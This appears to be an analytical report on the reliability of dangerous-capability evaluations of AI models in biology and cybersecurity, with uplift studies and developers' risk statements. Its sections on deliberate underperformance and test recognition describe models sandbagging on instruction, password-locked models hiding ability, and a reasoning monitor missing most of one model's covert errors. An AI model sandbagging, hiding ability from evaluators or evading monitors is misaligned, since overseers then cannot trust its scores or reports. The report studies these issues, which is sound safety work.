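Outside testers often have access only to the ordinary model, which may refuse dangerous tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) leaves refusals out of its scores and marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts. On the most sensitive of its three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, although the prompt was written to hide its purpose, so the test couldn't measure their ability on that task. *BioSecBench-Refusal*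 (2026) also leaves refused runs out of its pass rate, but it reports the refusal rate separately and distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider. It found that refusals varied between runs, so one run isn't enough to measure them.

### Correct answers that the grader misses

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested eight small open models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. They extracted answers from the models' written responses using either pattern matching or xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers.

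| Prompt | No answer found by pattern matching | Accuracy, pattern matching | Accuracy, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 0.6% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| No format given | 5.5% | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.2% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Reasoning seems to bring no benefit when pattern matching extracts the answers, but it adds 2.3 points over the fixed format when xFinder extracts them. In science and mathematics, pattern matching found no answer in 11.3% of the step-by-step responses.

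xFinder makes errors in the other direction. Molfese and colleagues gave it 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose final answer was another, which human readers would mark as invalid. The better version of xFinder recognized 1.9% of them. It also sometimes answered the question itself. When the researchers gave it deliberately ambiguous responses to ARC questions, it chose an option for up to 67.6% of them, and 82.3% of those choices were correct. The tested model would have received credit for xFinder's knowledge.

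These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and current models are probably better at following a required format. But one misconfigured pattern can still lower any model's score, so an evaluator should report how many responses had no readable answer and check some of them by hand.

Evaluators can read the probabilities of the answer letters instead of extracting an answer from the model's text, but *My Answer is C* found that these often conflict with the written answer, with mismatch rates over 60% in the worst cases. The mismatch remained even when the prompt forced the model to start with a letter. Letter probabilities may reveal knowledge that a written refusal hides, but they can also be uninformative if the model was about to begin with "Sure".

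### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation can make scores too low. Okonkwo and colleagues tested without solved examples, search or extended thinking, so even their corrected scores may be too low.

A test that allows only one attempt per task also understates what a persistent user could get from the model, if the user can tell which attempt worked. Telling which attempt worked is easier with a computer program than with laboratory instructions.

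More feedback seems to have changed the result on one ABC-Bench task, which is to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure with both harmful and harmless uses. In the ordinary test, the model could check its program in a simulator but didn't have to. Liu and colleagues then tried programs by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot. Whenever a program failed to load, an assistant gave the model the exact error message, and the model usually fixed the problem in one try. All three experiments produced the right DNA, a higher success rate than in the simulated test.

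Liu and colleagues suspect that the model hadn't always checked its work in the simulator. That is plausible, but the real experiments also used a different robot and gave the model photographs of the equipment. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Still, copying an error message takes no knowledge of biology, so a test without this feedback might underestimate what a beginner could achieve with the model.

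Readers often can't judge how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's dangerous abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that all three of the spring 2025 reports it reviewed were weak on listing elicitation conditions.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model does worse on a test than it could, to hide its ability. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models can be made to do worse on WMDP while keeping their general abilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of their experiments, in which the model was told to answer incorrectly if the right answer could reveal dangerous information. The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction to fail, but not that it would fail unprompted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a later experiment in which models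 that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more likely to underperform when asked.

OpenAI repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 WMDP questions. Both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when they were told to underperform. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors even when Sol had been told to hide them, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

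Anthropic looked for spontaneous sandbagging in 800 transcripts from its own biology and cyber tests. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader could recognize every case, the true rate would probably be below 0.4%. But a model that sandbags by giving plausible wrong answers might leave no sign of it in the transcript.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can detect deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the testers. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly and wrongly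 accused all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training was far better at restoring ability than at identifying which models had been sandbagging. Training on one correct example from the test brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. A single example can't teach a model a whole subject, so the models must already have had the knowledge. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, which made it hard to tell the two groups apart. This matters less for a safety test, because those increases also reveal ability that the original test missed.

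Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on an example from the test in question before relying on its score, because training on other tests didn't reliably work. They caution that ability may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

A model could also underperform by accident. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse might remove only the open refusals and leave it giving poor answers instead. The resulting helpful-only model could appear cooperative but still score below its true ability.

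### Models that recognize a test

To hide its ability only during tests, a model must be able to distinguish them from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity contains the information needed to recognize a test, but it doesn't show that the models act on it.

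In tests of deception and sabotage that the evaluator Apollo Research ran for OpenAI, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. For this reason, Apollo considers Astra's low rate of misbehavior weak evidence. Counting such remarks can miss cases where a model recognizes a test without writing that down. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and in one long simulated conversation the translations described a graded exercise well before anything similar appeared in the model's written reasoning.

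Recognizing a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score. Any model can probably tell that a list of multiple-choice questions is a test, and most try to answer the questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior, and another that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

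*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a model's accuracy changes with what it believes is at stake. Researchers give the model the same harmless task with and without a note calling it a test of dangerous capabilities. A lower score with the note would show that the label affects performance. The comparison would miss this effect if the model had already inferred the test's purpose without the note, but a harmless task makes that less likely.

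### Why the errors don't cancel out

Refusals and lucky guesses do not necessarily balance, even roughly. In the WMDP example, one model can answer 40% of the biology questions without guessing and the other 85%, and both pick the longest option on the rest. Suppose each also refuses 30% of the questions, whether or not it could answer them, and the evaluator counts refusals as wrong.

| Answers the model knows | Score without refusals | Score with refusals |
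|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67.6% | 47.3% |
| 85% | 91.9% | 64.3% |

The first model scores 7 points above what it knows and the second scores 21 points below, which shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to 17. Guessing helps the weaker model more, and refusals lower the stronger model's score more because they remove more correct answers. The distortion could be larger in practice, since some of the most capable recent models also refuse the most.

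In a system card, OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better elicitation could reveal more ability. This is true only if nothing has inflated the scores, and the same card says that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test, may be inflated because the model had seen past software vulnerabilities in training. Anthropic reports that the automatic grader for one biology test may err in both directions, rejecting valid solutions and accepting some that wouldn't work.

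An evaluator can't combine such errors into one correction without measuring each of them, but can state which way each probably pushes the score:

| Influence | Likely direction | What to publish with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in the options | Up | Accuracy without the question |
| Leaked questions | Up | Score on new questions of equal difficulty |
| Refusals counted as wrong | Down | Refusal rate and a helpful-only score |
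| Refusals counted as correct | Up | The same |
| Pattern matching that misses answers | Down | Share of responses with no readable answer |
| A model that extracts answers | Often up | Error rate on a sample checked by hand |
| Weak elicitation | Down | Prompts, tools, attempts and reasoning limits |
| Deliberate underperformance | Down | Score after training on a few correct examples |

The errors most worth checking are those that could change the verdict. These are errors that raised the score if it is above a danger threshold, or lowered it if it is below. Astra scored 55.78% on virology troubleshooting, far above the 31% threshold even with refusals counted as wrong, so better elicitation wouldn't change that verdict. On the test about errors in published protocols, Astra stays below the threshold even when every refusal counts as correct. Before treating that result as reassuring,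 a tester would need to check for weak elicitation, strict grading and deliberate underperformance.

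## What test scores say about real danger

Even if a tester has dealt with all of these errors and knows exactly what share of a biology test a model can answer, a developer deciding whether to release the model still needs to know how much it would help someone cause harm.

### From a right answer to harm

An argument from a test score to real danger has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

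| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model knows the relevant facts | Correct answers to new questions, without help from clues |
| It can solve practical problems | Success on problems like those in real work, compared with experts |
| It helps people | People with the model do better than similar people without it |
| The help leads to harm | Knowledge of who would attack, what they could obtain and what would still stop them |

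The third claim is about uplift, or how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. A model can answer every question and still provide no uplift if its users could have found the same answers with a search engine.

Help with one part of a project may also do little to improve the chance of completing it. If a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the
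project succeeds 3% of the time. If a model makes one step certain, this rises to only 6%. If it instead raises the chance at every step to 70%, the project succeeds 17% of the time. A high score on one skill therefore matters most if lacking that skill is what usually stops people.

### Three biology tests

Epoch AI found that three public tests appeared most often in developers' biological evaluations. Epoch thought many of the questions in one of them, WMDP, resembled science quiz questions. WMDP therefore tests the first claim, although clues in the answer options may also help a model choose correctly.

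LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, covers skills that a biology research assistant needs, such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and checking laboratory protocols. Each protocol question contains a published protocol with an artificial error that the model has to find. Epoch doubts that these errors resemble real ones and points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. LAB-Bench also covers general biology, not the dangerous parts.

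The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, has questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment or how to fix it, and they often include a photograph. The writers looked for problems whose answers aren't online and often depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice rather than books. Epoch considers VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two.

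Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions from their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

The experts' low average is partly due to the format. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for identifying all the true ones and no others. On questions with five statements, someone with a 74% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, would average 22%, the same as the experts. Someone with about an 89.5% chance would average 57%.

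This format makes clues in the wording less useful. A test-taker who can tell true statements from false ones by their style 60% of the time would get all five statements right on only 8% of questions, compared with 3% for blind guessing.

*Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's April 2026 tests, reports that recent Claude models scored between 40% and 57% on VCT, above the experts' 22%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. If every question had five statements, Mythos Preview would be making about 60% fewer mistakes per statement than the experts, which is a large lead but less dramatic than the raw scores suggest.

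A model's score of 57% suggests that most of the answer key is sound, even though experts score only 22%, because a model would rarely match a wrong set of five true-or-false judgments by luck. This reasoning fails if the questions have leaked or the models share the writers' mistakes. VCT is good evidence for the second claim, but it can't show that a novice would recognize a problem, describe it properly and carry out the advice.

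### Epoch's assessment of developers' tests

In June 2025 Epoch reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological testing. Benchmarks with automatic grading made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Models scored near the maximum on most public benchmarks, with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as the main exception. Epoch found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

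The remaining tests were hard to judge because developers gave so few details. In one trial, Anthropic measured how well people planned to acquire a bioweapon with and without Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic didn't report whether scores could go above 100%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* confirms that such gaps were common. Opus 4's report met at most 11 of 23 STREAM criteria for any one test, even counting partial disclosure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's met at most 5 of 19.

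Skeptics object that making a biological weapon takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Written tests can't settle either objection. Epoch accepts both but thinks people may overstate them, because virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory.

Epoch concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Opus 4. These conclusions are consistent because a precaution requires less evidence than a claim that the danger exists.

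Epoch also argues that a low score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. For example, suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that dangerous models pass a quiz 95% of the time and harmless ones 80% of the time. A pass raises the chance of danger only to 23%, but a fail lowers it to 6%. If a better test cut the harmless models' pass rate to 20%, a pass would raise the chance of danger to 54%.

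A low score is reassuring only if dangerous models almost always score high. If refusals or weak elicitation make them score low as often as harmless models do, neither a low score nor a high one helps distinguish the two.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested uplift directly, on work done at a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, who had no science background, answered written questions from several benchmarks over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

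| Test | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models beat the experts' average on VCT, and beat experts on two of the three other tests with an expert baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

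The experiment has several weaknesses. All the results on written questions come from the same ten people, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few participants also found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam online. Novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the interaction between people and models, but leaked questions and web searches could explain some of it.

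On most tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models. On LAB-Bench, for example, the model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. Participants often checked the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better, so participants were probably rejecting some correct answers.

The study is also limited in what it can show about uplift because the participants received the same expertly written questions as the models. A novice who copied each question into a chatbot and copied the answer back would have scored about as well as the chatbot. The written part shows that ordinary people can get a model to answer test questions, but in a real project they would first have to work out what to ask.

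The long-form virology task shows how much the comparison group matters. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. They suspect that providing the paper removed the hardest part of the task, which was finding the right source. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

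According to the study, 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That includes anyone whose questions never triggered a refusal. The percentages published for this behavior are consistent with a group of 77, more people than the study had, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus of the kind used in gene therapy.

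An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The models ran without the usual safety filters. Staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether people finished three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and the success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without them.

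There were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models succeeded at growing cells more often than the other group (68.8% against 55.3%, *p* = 0.059) and about six days sooner. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

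The trial is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to do so. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the results make a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

Benchmark scores had suggested a larger effect. The leading reasoning model of that period had outscored 94% of expert virologists on VCT, and novices in both studies were given models of that generation. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio converts to correct answers being roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times as likely with a model, a range that barely overlaps with the laboratory estimate.

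The gap has several plausible causes. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image, though VCT questions often include one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Using models more didn't predict success at growing cells, so a lack of effort can't be the whole explanation.

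We can't tell from Hong and colleagues' trial how much today's models would help, because they are more than a year newer than those tested and people have had time to learn to use them. In Anthropic's April 2026 virology trial, participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 (*Section 2*). Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a paid volunteer.

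### How developers reached their risk decisions

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with CB-1 ability could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 ability could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model has CB-1 ability but not CB-2 ability. In its automated tests for CB-2, models design RNA sequences and predict how changes to a virus's shell affect its function. Anthropic also used tests run by people. These tests are harder to pass by guessing than a multiple-choice quiz, and they are closer to the work the threshold describes.

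The same card describes a test of simulated influence campaigns, on which the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated people. Those are fair reasons not to claim that the model can manipulate real people, but they don't show that it can't, so Anthropic needs a harder or more realistic test.

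OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra rely more on written questions. Astra scored far above OpenAI's threshold on virology troubleshooting, which supports the claim that it can solve practical problems. The score is weak evidence of how much Astra would help a novice, because the laboratory trial found only a modest benefit from models that had also beaten experts on written tests.

Developers' exact wording matters when judging whether they have overclaimed:

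| Model | Ability | Developer's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Helping people with basic science training to develop weapons | "could no longer confidently rule out" |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | CB-1 | "we treat the model as having" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1 | "we judge that the model has" |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber ability | "we cannot rule out" |
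| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyber ability | "meets our Critical threshold" |

"We cannot rule it out" is a claim about the evidence, and a near-perfect score on an easy quiz is enough to justify it, because a test that every strong model passes can't rule anything out. Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 precautionary for this reason. Pointing out flaws in the quizzes didn't refute that decision. The evidence also didn't support journalists or officials who took the decision to mean that Opus 4 could help amateurs build weapons.

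A developer with poor tests can say of any capable model that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, so the statement may reflect the quality of the tests more than the model's ability. To be useful, the statement should specify what result would have ruled the ability out.

Saying that a model has an ability requires positive evidence. Anthropic's wording on CB-1 shifted to this kind of claim after an intermediate phrase, "we treat the model as having", that could be read either way. The claim about Mythos 5.1 needs evidence of uplift. The published laboratory trial used older models, so it can neither support nor refute that claim.

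A claim that a model lacks an ability also needs evidence. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader who saw only that Mythos 5 was below the threshold would have missed both the uncertainty and the potential danger.

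### What happened in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI couldn't yet rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 3, less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

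An outside test later supported that judgment. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, this one had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and median cost as $168.

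The conditions favored the models in some ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated defenses were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though no login details.
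- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The models also had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as a lower bound on their ability. The setup error alone can't explain the success, since Sol failed every attempt on the same network.

Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate were below 78%. But that figure applies to one network, and more runs on the same network can't show how the model would do on others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a broader test on real software and hardware. Astra solved none of the challenges rated Elite and 39% of those rated Hard, compared with 17% for Sol.

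Most of the biases in multiple-choice tests can't affect a result like this one. A model can't get through a network by picking the longest option, and the network was new, so its solution couldn't have leaked into the training data. Uplift is also easier to judge here. In biology, a person has to turn a model's advice into laboratory work, but here the model carried out the whole attack, so its user would need little skill beyond getting access to a version without safeguards.

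This success shows why it was wrong to dismiss the August warning just because it was worded as "cannot rule out". Flaws in a quiz are a reason to give its score less weight, but they aren't evidence that a model is safe. The success doesn't show that models are equally dangerous in biology, where the need for materials and manual work is still an obstacle.
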